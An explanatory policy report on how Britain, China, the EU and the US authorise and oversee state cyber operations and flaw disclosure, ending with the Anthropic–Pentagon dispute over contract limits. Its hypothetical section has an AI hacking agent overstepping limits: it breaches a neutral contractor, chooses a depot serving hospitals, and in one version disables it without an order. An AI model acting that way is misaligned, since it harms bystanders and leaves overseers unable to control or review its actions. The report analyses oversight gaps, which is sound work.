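An intelligence agency that has permission to keep a flaw still needs separate permission to use it. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the agency generally needs an "equipment interference" warrant to hack a device for information. A minister must first decide that the hacking is necessary and proportionate, meaning that its expected value justifies the intrusion. A Judicial Commissioner, one of the senior judges under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, then reviews the minister's decision before the warrant can take effect. If the judge refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to reconsider, but a second refusal is final. In an emergency, the minister can issue the warrant first, and a judge must then approve or reject it within three working days.

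"Bulk" warrants cover many foreign devices at once. The judge approves a general description of the hacking, and GCHQ staff later record why each use is justified. In 2022 IPCO found GCHQ's operations consistent with the warrants, but recommended that the warrants' wording follow the applications more closely. Outsiders can't easily tell how demanding the judges are. They refused few applications in 2023, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025), which could mean that agencies prepare their cases well or that judges defer to ministers on national security.

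The two-stage approval doesn't cover every operation, because equipment interference warrants are for obtaining information and a cyber effects operation may only need to damage or disrupt a system. The Foreign Secretary can instead authorise acts abroad under section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994. No judge has to approve these authorisations beforehand, though IPCO inspects them afterwards.

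That later check depends on access to the documents. In November 2023 inspectors learned of documents that officials had cited in applications for some section 7 authorisations, and asked to see them. The Foreign Secretary refused on 3 July 2024, saying they fell outside the commissioner's remit. No public authority had refused the commissioner a document before. A new Foreign Secretary released them in September, after the commissioner formally demanded them under the office's legal powers. IPCO did not say whether the authorisations concerned cyber operations, but the dispute shows that a minister can delay the only independent review of a section 7 decision for months.

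The National Cyber Force carries out many of Britain's effects operations. The government created it in 2020 with staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and the foreign intelligence service, MI6, and it relies on warrants and authorisations that GCHQ obtains. The force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) sets out three principles. "Accountable" means legal and ethical, "precise" means carefully timed and targeted, and "calibrated" means that planners assess the effects of an operation, including the risk of escalation. The force prefers to make an adversary doubt its data or equipment over time, because the adversary may quickly replace a system that stops working.

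The public can rarely test whether an operation met these principles, because the force says that as a general rule it "cannot and do[es] not avow" its operations. IPCO's inspectors, who can see secret material, concluded in 2022 that the force had strong structures for managing its operations lawfully. *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), a collection that the force funded, describes an almost complete lack of primary evidence on what the force has done. One chapter argues that the commitment to responsibility may prevent effective campaigns in wartime, while another argues that precision, accountability and calibration could make operations more effective.

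### What the AI Security Institute adds

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science and technology department. It tests frontier models and publishes evaluations, research and testing software, but it does not approve hacking operations and has no named seat in the equities process. On 23 July 2026, it and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results.

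One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code it chose, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In another test, the models had to break through a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' external safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance.

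Such tests help outsiders judge how quickly attack skills are spreading to models that nobody can withdraw. They don't show which models GCHQ uses or what it finds with them. The institute could also find a previously unknown flaw in real software during a test. Because the institute is part of a government department, such a discovery would raise the question that IPCO put to GCHQ in 2022 about flaws found elsewhere in government.

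### China's 48-hour rule

In July 2021 China's industry ministry, police ministry and internet regulator issued the *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, which took effect that September. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it within two days to a platform run by the industry ministry. The report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical features and the type and extent of harm it could cause. The duty applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw and the company has no fix. It can also apply to foreign companies that supply products from within China.

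The rules encourage but do not require independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. In late 2021 a researcher at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool used across the internet, and told the American foundation that maintains the tool. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not reported the flaw promptly. The tool was not Alibaba's own product, so the written two-day reporting duty did not clearly apply. After the suspension, a Chinese company would have had good reason to report flaws in other people's software as well.

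The industry ministry passes flaw reports to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team, and to a centre under the police ministry. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that CNCERT/CC shared such reports with partners that included a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a security company with links to military hackers. The security ministry also runs its own flaw database, which receives findings from security companies.

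Some evidence suggests that China uses these reports for attacks. In its *Digital Defense Report 2022*, Microsoft wrote that greater use of zero-days by Chinese groups "likely" reflected the first full year of the reporting rules. Earlier cases suggest the same. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that an iPhone exploit from a Chinese hacking contest in 2018 was used to spy on Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaw. Recorded Future, a security company, found in 2017 that the security ministry's database was slow to publish some severe flaws. It later found that the database's operators had changed the original publication dates of more than 260 entries. The delays would make sense if the ministry first assessed whether its hackers could use the flaws.

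The route by which reports reach state security is well documented, but its contribution to attacks is still unproven. Cary and Del Rosso showed that state security had access to reports, but did not trace a particular attack back to one. The two older cases predate the rules and show that the security ministry had other ways to obtain flaws. The security company Mandiant, and then Google after buying it, linked Chinese state groups to eight zero-days in 2021, seven in 2022, twelve in 2023 and five in 2024. That is not a steady increase, but the counts miss undetected attacks, so they cannot rule out an effect. China's authorities say the rules are meant to get flaws repaired and stop details from leaking.

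Microsoft has nevertheless treated the reporting duty as a risk. In 2025, after Chinese groups exploited flaws in SharePoint, it investigated whether somebody had leaked information from a programme that gives security companies early notice of flaws. It then stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China.

China's main recent legal change on AI is an amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. A new article supports AI research and calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision. The two-day rule still applies, and AI makes it more powerful. A company that used a model to find hundreds of flaws in its products would have to report them all within two days, though repairs might take months. Until the flaws were fixed, the government would hold a list of exploitable weaknesses,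 including some in products that foreigners use.

### The European Union's reporting duty

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products that contain software or connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold.

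The duty is narrower than China's because it applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. A company whose AI model finds a thousand unexploited flaws therefore doesn't have to report any of them under this rule. Good-faith demonstrations by researchers don't count as exploitation.

In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security specialists objected to it in an open letter. They warned that it would give many government agencies access to a running list of unfixed flaws, which intelligence services would be tempted to use and thieves would try to steal. They wanted the law to explicitly ban the use of the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, and to require companies to report a flaw only after a fix was available.

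Lawmakers kept the early deadline and did not adopt the ban. They allowed national teams to delay sharing a report on security grounds and, in exceptional cases, to withhold details from ENISA for a time. The first warning need not contain enough technical detail to build an exploit. The store is less valuable than China's because of these limits and because attackers are already using every flaw in it. But a government could still learn of a usable flaw before most of the people attacked with it do, and the Act leaves it to national law whether an intelligence agency may ask the national team for that flaw.

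That gap follows from the EU treaties, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU has no bloc-wide equities process, and only some member states have their own. In 2018 Jaya Baloo, then head of information security at the Dutch telecoms company KPN, complained that there was no such process and that law enforcement and intelligence agencies did not share flaws, Tech Monitor reported.

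### The exclusions for national security

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a government agency or a private contractor. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and to an intelligence agency, the Act still covers the civilian version, but not the agency's use of a copy adapted solely for espionage. The maker of a powerful general-purpose model on the European market must still assess and reduce serious risks, including those from the model's hacking abilities, but the Act gives EU officials no power to review an agency's choice of target.

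The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the European Union and includes Britain, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights obligations. The convention therefore restates existing limits on intelligence agencies and adds no inspector to enforce them.

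Supporters of such exclusions can point out that regulators who mainly supervise commercial products lack the clearance and expertise to judge a secret operation. That is a reason to give the job to another body, as Britain has partly done with IPCO, rather than to have no independent review.

### Who hears first, and who can check

| | When a maker must tell the government | Who hears first in government | Who can check later use by intelligence agencies |
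|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No general duty to report flaws | Whoever the finder chooses; GCHQ if it finds the flaw itself | IPCO and a parliamentary committee; a judge approves many hacking warrants in advance |
| China | Within two days, for any flaw in its products | The industry ministry | No published independent check |
| European Union | Within 24 hours, for flaws under attack | A national security team and ENISA | Depends on the member state |

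A company that sells in several markets can face more than one of these rules. Suppose a European manufacturer with a Chinese subsidiary uses AI to find a serious flaw in its routers that nobody has exploited. The manufacturer may have to tell China's industry ministry within two days, but it has no duty under the Cyber Resilience Act to tell any European government. If China's security ministry then obtained the report and used the flaw, the manufacturer's home government might not learn of the flaw until after the attack.

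Courts are another check in Britain and the EU, because people can bring claims under the European Convention on Human Rights, but secrecy makes such cases slow and rare. Campaigners challenged Britain's bulk interception in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. The European Court of Human Rights gave its final ruling against parts of the system in 2021, and GCHQ was still changing its practices in response the following year.

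## How the United States approves military and intelligence cyber operations

American hacking of foreign targets abroad generally doesn't need a judge's approval, though many British hacking operations do. Who approves an operation, and which members of Congress hear about it, depends on whether the government's lawyers class it as military activity, intelligence collection or covert action.

### Title 10 and Title 50

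Permanent US federal laws are grouped into numbered titles. Title 10 covers the armed forces, and Title 50 includes most of the law on intelligence agencies. When officials call an operation "Title 10", they mean that it runs through the military chain of command, from the president to the Secretary of Defense to a commander. "Title 50" usually means collecting intelligence or acting covertly. These labels are a little misleading, because military personnel often take part in Title 50 activities. *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (2024) argues that the distinction is outdated for cyber operations because the two kinds are so hard to tell apart.

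The law professor Robert Chesney writes in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* that the covert-action rules apply to every part of the government, not just the intelligence agencies. But the rules exclude several kinds of activity, including those whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence and "traditional" military activities.

Suppose a team breaks into a foreign ministry's mail server and reads the mail for a year. The president doesn't have to sign anything because the operation's primary purpose is intelligence, though the congressional intelligence committees must hear about significant collection. If the team then secretly wipes the server, the intelligence exception doesn't cover the wiping, even if the team uses the same access and tools. The wiping is either a traditional military activity or covert action, and for covert action the president must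 first sign a finding that it is necessary.

In 1974 Congress began requiring a presidential finding for covert operations, so that presidents could no longer claim not to have known about them. Chesney thinks the requirement also improves decisions, because a president who must answer personally for an operation has a reason to screen out bad ideas. Administrations have since added a review in which other departments, such as State, can object. The military has an incentive to label its operations as military activity rather than covert action, because this avoids both the finding and the intelligence committees.

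### What Congress settled in the 2019 defence act

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether secret hacking by the military could count as a "traditional" military activity. Some asked whether it resembled older kinds of military operation. Others applied a compromise between Congress and the first President Bush. It required service members to command and carry out the activity, and either hostilities had to be under way or the country's leaders had to have approved planning for them. Neither test suited the constant hacking between states that are not at war. Lawmakers complained that the dispute had limited the Pentagon, outside areas of active hostilities, to proposing operations it could conduct openly from traceable equipment.

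The defence act for the 2019 fiscal year, which became law in August 2018, resolved the dispute in the military's favour. It classed clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activity, and defined "clandestine" to include operations that the government intends to deny as well as those it hopes nobody will notice. The act requires the president or the Secretary of Defense to authorise each such operation, but the authorisation need not be in writing, and the secretary can give it without the White House. The act also lists the purposes an operation may serve, but one is whatever the president or secretary directs, so Chesney doubts that the list excludes much.

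Another section of the act authorises Cyber Command to disrupt Russia, China, North Korea or Iran during an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks on the United States. A later law, passed in 2022 and included in the notes to section 394 in the U.S. Code, lets the president authorise operations against any foreign power conducting such a campaign against the government or critical infrastructure. A 2023 law adds operations against Mexican criminal organisations.

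For operations that no statute covers, presidents rely on their constitutional power as commander-in-chief. The Justice Department holds that a president needs Congress's approval only for "war", meaning prolonged and substantial fighting that usually puts American troops at risk. Administrations take much the same view of the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that limits unauthorised hostilities to sixty days. Hacking from Maryland puts no soldiers in danger, so on this reading the sixty-day limit almost never applies. Chesney calls the underlying idea of military power increasingly dated, because a state can now do serious harm without sending anyone abroad.

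### The presidents' secret rules

Within these statutes, each president decides how much to approve personally. President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012, and the *Guardian* published it in June 2013 after Edward Snowden leaked it. The directive required the president's approval for any operation "reasonably likely to result in significant consequences". These included deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to its economy or foreign policy. Other departments helped review proposed operations, and military officers complained that the process was slow.

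In August 2018 President Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Its text is still secret, but officials have said the main change is that the president can delegate defined kinds of operation to the Secretary of Defense, who can then approve them without a new White House review each time. An adversary may move to new servers within weeks, so a slow approval can come too late to be useful. But faster approval leaves less time for a diplomat to point out that the target is on an ally's network, or for an intelligence agency to object that the attack would expose its own access to the target.

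Members of the House Armed Services Committee pressed for more than a year to read the memorandum. The 2020 defence act then required the secretary to tell the armed services committees within fifteen days of the president delegating authority over cyber operations. The secretary must also report any concept of operations approved under that authority, including its objectives, planned activities and the countries where they may take place.

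The Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13 in 2022. In November of that year, CyberScoop reported that officials had settled on modest changes, which gave the White House and the State Department more visibility but left the Pentagon with broad powers. The second Trump administration planned to re-examine the memorandum as part of its new cyber strategy, according to a Nextgov/FCW report excerpted in Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. No rewritten version has been made public, so outsiders can't say exactly which operations the secretary may now approve alone.

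The government is meanwhile widening the uses of such operations. In May 2026 the administration listed cyber operations among its responses to terrorism (Nextgov/FCW, *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy*, 2026). In August it set up a programme for companies, under government control, to help conduct operations against criminals (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, 2026).

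### What Congress hears, and when

| What happens | Who in Congress hears | When |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Intelligence committees, or eight leaders | Normally before it starts |
| Significant intelligence collection | Intelligence committees | As it goes on |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| Use of an approved cyber weapon | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
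| President delegates authority to the secretary | Armed services committees | Within 15 days |
| Any military cyber operation | Defence committees | At a quarterly briefing |

The defence committees are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations*, they receive written notice after the operation, so the notice gives them no chance to object beforehand. If news of the operation leaks, they must be notified immediately.

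Whether Congress hears about a military cyber operation within two days depends largely on whether the operation counts as "sensitive". The current definition, part of which appears on the legal website FindLaw, covers operations that the armed forces carry out to cause a cyber effect against a foreign terrorist organisation, or against a country with which the United States is not in hostilities, or not publicly so. Since a 2021 amendment, the operation must also carry at least a medium risk of an outcome such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection. The secretary can add other operations. The military estimates these risks itself, so optimistic estimates can reduce what it reports to Congress within two days.

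The 48-hour rule may also not cover the long period before an attack. Armed forces often break into a system months or years in advance so they can disable it if war begins. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argues that the rule does not change the oversight of some of these preparatory operations. The quarterly briefing should still cover them, but a committee might not learn for up to three months that American hackers are inside a foreign power grid.

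Congress receives earlier notice of covert action. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may tell only eight members: the two parties' leaders in each chamber, and the chair and most senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must give written reasons for this restriction and review it after 180 days. The other committee members receive only a general description of the operation. In rare cases, the president can delay even the notice to the eight, but must then explain why.

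None of these members has a veto. They can object in private, or try to cut off funding through a law, which the rest of Congress would have to pass without knowing the details. The eight can't ordinarily consult their own staff or expert colleagues, so they may struggle to judge a technical plan. Presidents defend the restriction as a way to prevent leaks.

### What lawyers and inspectors general can stop

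Military lawyers advise commanders on each operation and its targets. They check both against the authority that the president or secretary has given, American law, and the law of armed conflict where it applies. The commander decides, but a lawyer's objection carries weight because an officer who ignores it risks breaking the law. Lawyers have few specific prohibitions to apply. Chesney notes that no American statute or executive order flatly forbids the military to plant malicious code in the controls of a foreign country's electricity grid. The international rules lawyers rely on are general and were written for all kinds of force.

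The military also reviews whether a new cyber weapon is lawful under international law. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for cyber weapons*, the secretary must send Congress the combined results of these reviews every quarter. Combined results do little to help a committee question the review of a particular tool.

Inspectors general investigate waste, abuse and illegality from inside a department. With the right clearances they can read records that no court or journalist will see, but they usually investigate after an operation and can only recommend changes. The Secretary of Defense can block an investigation that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence if secrecy is necessary for national security, but must then explain the decision to Congress. The CIA's director has a similar power. Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. In January 2025, President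 Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

### The rules on AI itself

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI, with a framework that sorted the government's uses of AI by risk. The framework prohibited some uses, such as removing human judgement from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system under realistic conditions and train people to oversee it. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements.

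The high-impact list included malicious software designed to let AI do any of three things without human oversight: rewrite code in ways that risked unintended behaviour, spread by itself, or disrupt critical infrastructure. An agency could use such software only after doing the assessment and testing or obtaining a waiver.

President Trump ended that framework on 5 June 2026 by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 is eight years newer than NSPM-13 because Trump's second administration restarted the numbering. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the replacement has no comparable list of prohibited and high-impact uses.

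The new memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use. Contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling a model the military depends on, an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But the memorandum has no rule on when a person must approve an AI system's next step in a cyber operation.

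More detailed rules may exist in secret. The White House ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The policy is supposed to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those rules set minimum safeguards for AI they class as high-impact. The new policy could therefore restore something like the old framework, though the public may never see how it treats hacking.

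The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, number 3000.09, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". These capabilities are therefore exempt from the directive's requirements that senior officials review many autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them, and that designs leave appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The exemption is older than today's AI agents, since CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes it in the previous version too.

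NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense with concerns that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or limit human judgement. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* was still discussing what the update should contain as the deadline arrived. Congress has asked for notice of waivers under the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. These notices would not reveal cyber agents, which need no waiver because the directive doesn't apply to them.

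The administration wants to use more AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions by themselves. Its seven-page cyber strategy of 6 March 2026 promises to adopt "agentic AI in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption", as quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. The word "disruption" extends the promise beyond defending American networks, and *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (Fattahi, 2026) describes the document as a shift towards offensive operations. The Just Security article argues that high-risk operations by the most capable agents should require executive-level authorisation, much as covert action does by law.

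*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Army Cyber Institute, similarly finds that existing rules assume human decision-makers. It also finds that recent executive orders encouraged the use of AI without creating new policies, laws or authorities for it in cyber operations.

### An agent that chooses its own route

Suppose Cyber Command wants to be able to cut off fuel to a foreign army with which the United States is not at war. It tells an AI agent to enter the army's logistics network, find a way to stop the fuel and be ready to use it. The agent breaks into a software contractor in a neutral country. There it finds a previously unknown flaw in the program that sends out updates, and uses the flaw to reach the army's network. It decides that the easiest target is the control system of a fuel depot that also supplies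 civilian hospitals.

Before the launch, lawyers would review the agent as a weapon if the military intended to use it as one. They could study how it behaved in tests, but it would write new attack code during the operation. No public rule settles whether each new piece of code is a separate weapon that needs its own review. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to the agent. The rescinded 2024 framework might well have treated it as high-impact.

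The president or the Secretary of Defense would then authorise the operation. If the secretary did so under delegated authority, the armed services committees would receive the concept of operations within fifteen days. It would describe the army and the objective but could not mention the contractor, because nobody yet knew the agent would go there.

As supporters of the present rules can point out, human hackers also choose their route during an operation, and commanders approve an objective and some limits, not every step. But a person who unexpectedly lands on a neutral company's server can stop and call a lawyer, whereas an AI agent will stop only if its designers have made it do so, which the statutes on cyber operations don't require. Commanders could set that limit themselves, for example by having the agent ask permission before it enters a new country or organisation. This would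 slow the operation and create more messages for the other side to detect.

The break-in at the contractor probably wouldn't trigger a separate 48-hour notice, because Cyber Command intended no effect on the neutral country. It belongs in the quarterly briefing if someone has noticed it in the agent's records. Whether the State Department must be told about it first depends on the secret text of NSPM-13 or any successor.

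The flaw in the update program should go to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, since what a government's AI agent discovers presumably counts as the government's own discovery. But an analyst must first recognise that the flaw is new, and the exemption for sensitive operations might apply. Meanwhile, the contractor's other customers remain exposed to the flaw.

Now suppose the commander orders the agent to stop the fuel, and it shuts down the depot. The committees should hear within 48 hours if planners had rated one of the listed risks as medium or high. But the planners assessed an army's logistics network, and the agent picked a depot that hospitals need. The statute doesn't say whether anyone must redo the estimate when software changes the target. It is also unclear when the 48 hours begin if the agent keeps working for weeks, because they start after the "operation" rather than after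 each action.

The law of armed conflict, where it applies, would still require somebody to weigh the harm to the hospitals against the military gain. Dotterrer and colleagues ask how anyone can ensure compliance if no human makes that judgement. They also cite research suggesting that AI does not always need a human in the loop to act in the spirit of that law, and that it may avoid some mistakes people make under stress. Even if that holds for this agent, a commander would need evidence of it before the launch, from tests on a network like the one it will enter.

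The law is less clear if an intelligence agency sends the same agent only to read the army's files. The mission needs no finding because it is intelligence collection. But if the agent then disables the depot without an order, perhaps because it has misunderstood its instructions, it has caused the kind of secret effect for which a president must normally sign a finding first. A finding can't authorise a covert action retroactively. The agency's lawyers might argue that no covert action took place, because the primary purpose was still intelligence or because nobody intended to influence conditions abroad. If that argument held, no official would have had to approve the mission's most serious consequence. The intelligence committees should still hear about it, at least as a significant intelligence failure.

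An inspector general could investigate either version afterwards, unless the secretary or agency head blocked the inquiry. The investigation would depend on the agent's own records, and an agent that avoids detection by rarely contacting its operators may leave very few.

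## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

A company that supplies an AI model to the armed forces can try to limit the model's use through the contract. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two such limits. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Two federal courts have since reached opposite rulings on the designation.

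### What the existing terms allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history, mostly from undisputed facts, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

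Anthropic trains its commercial models to refuse some requests, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful use as it happens, and makes customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov had looser restrictions. Its monitoring software gave each request a risk score but couldn't block any, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The usage policy for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

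The two prohibitions therefore did not cover ordinary offensive hacking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed "cyber operations" among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude when he refused to drop the prohibitions. But the restrictions might have mattered in unusual cases. If an AI agent chose to shut down a hospital's power supply and patients died, lawyers could argue over whether that was lethal autonomous warfare. An operation that copied a foreign company's records on millions of Americans might count as mass surveillance.

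### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would now have broken a general policy.

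In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each prohibition. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of every American's life. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this if the law allows it.

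Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought today's models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and thought they might be critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted. He agreed that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. He also accepted that it could choose another supplier, and offered to help with the change.

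The government's main argument was that a supplier should not set the limits on how the military uses AI. President Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, Congress and other elected officials decide what the armed forces may do, and a supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes part of that decision away from them.

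Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also had practical objections. He said that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders had expected officials to call them for permission in real time if the Pentagon needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a live military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty during operations if it reserves control over lawful uses.

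The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, DW reported. If so, Anthropic's two prohibitions would have restricted the Pentagon little. But a commander would need to know in advance that Anthropic interpreted them the same way. Fortune (2026) noted that the two sides might define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently.

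Anthropic had its own reason not to rely on Parnell's assurance. A contract allowing "all lawful uses" would permit more whenever the law became more permissive. For instance, the Pentagon can rewrite its rule on human judgement over autonomous weapons, because the rule is a department directive. A prohibition in the contract would still apply after such a change, unless Anthropic agreed to remove it.

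### From the ultimatum to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

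The Pentagon offered new wording before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune the wording came with "legalese" that would let the military disregard the safeguards at will. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

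### What the designation means in law

Hegseth used two laws. Congress passed the older one, now section 3252 of Title 10, because it feared that foreign spies or other enemies could hide malicious code in equipment the Pentagon bought. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The secretary can exclude a supplier that poses this risk from contracts and subcontracts for those systems, but only after he determines in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tells Congress which ones he considered.

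Section 3252 gives the secretary no power over other agencies' purchases or a defence contractor's unrelated business. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. They also told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon and as a general tool for writing software that goes into a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

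The second law, section 4713 of Title 41, dates from 2018 and defines the risk more broadly. The risk may come from "any person" and includes attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. An agency head must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before acting, but can postpone both for urgent national security reasons. Challenges under this law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in California.

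| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

### Why the courts disagreed

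In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, because the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government's files contained no evidence that anyone had considered a less intrusive measure, such as ending the contract.

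The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael first said that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, government lawyers argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" replacement. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests every new model before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

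The D.C. Circuit took a different view of similar facts, and on 8 April it declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that the company would change Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorised.

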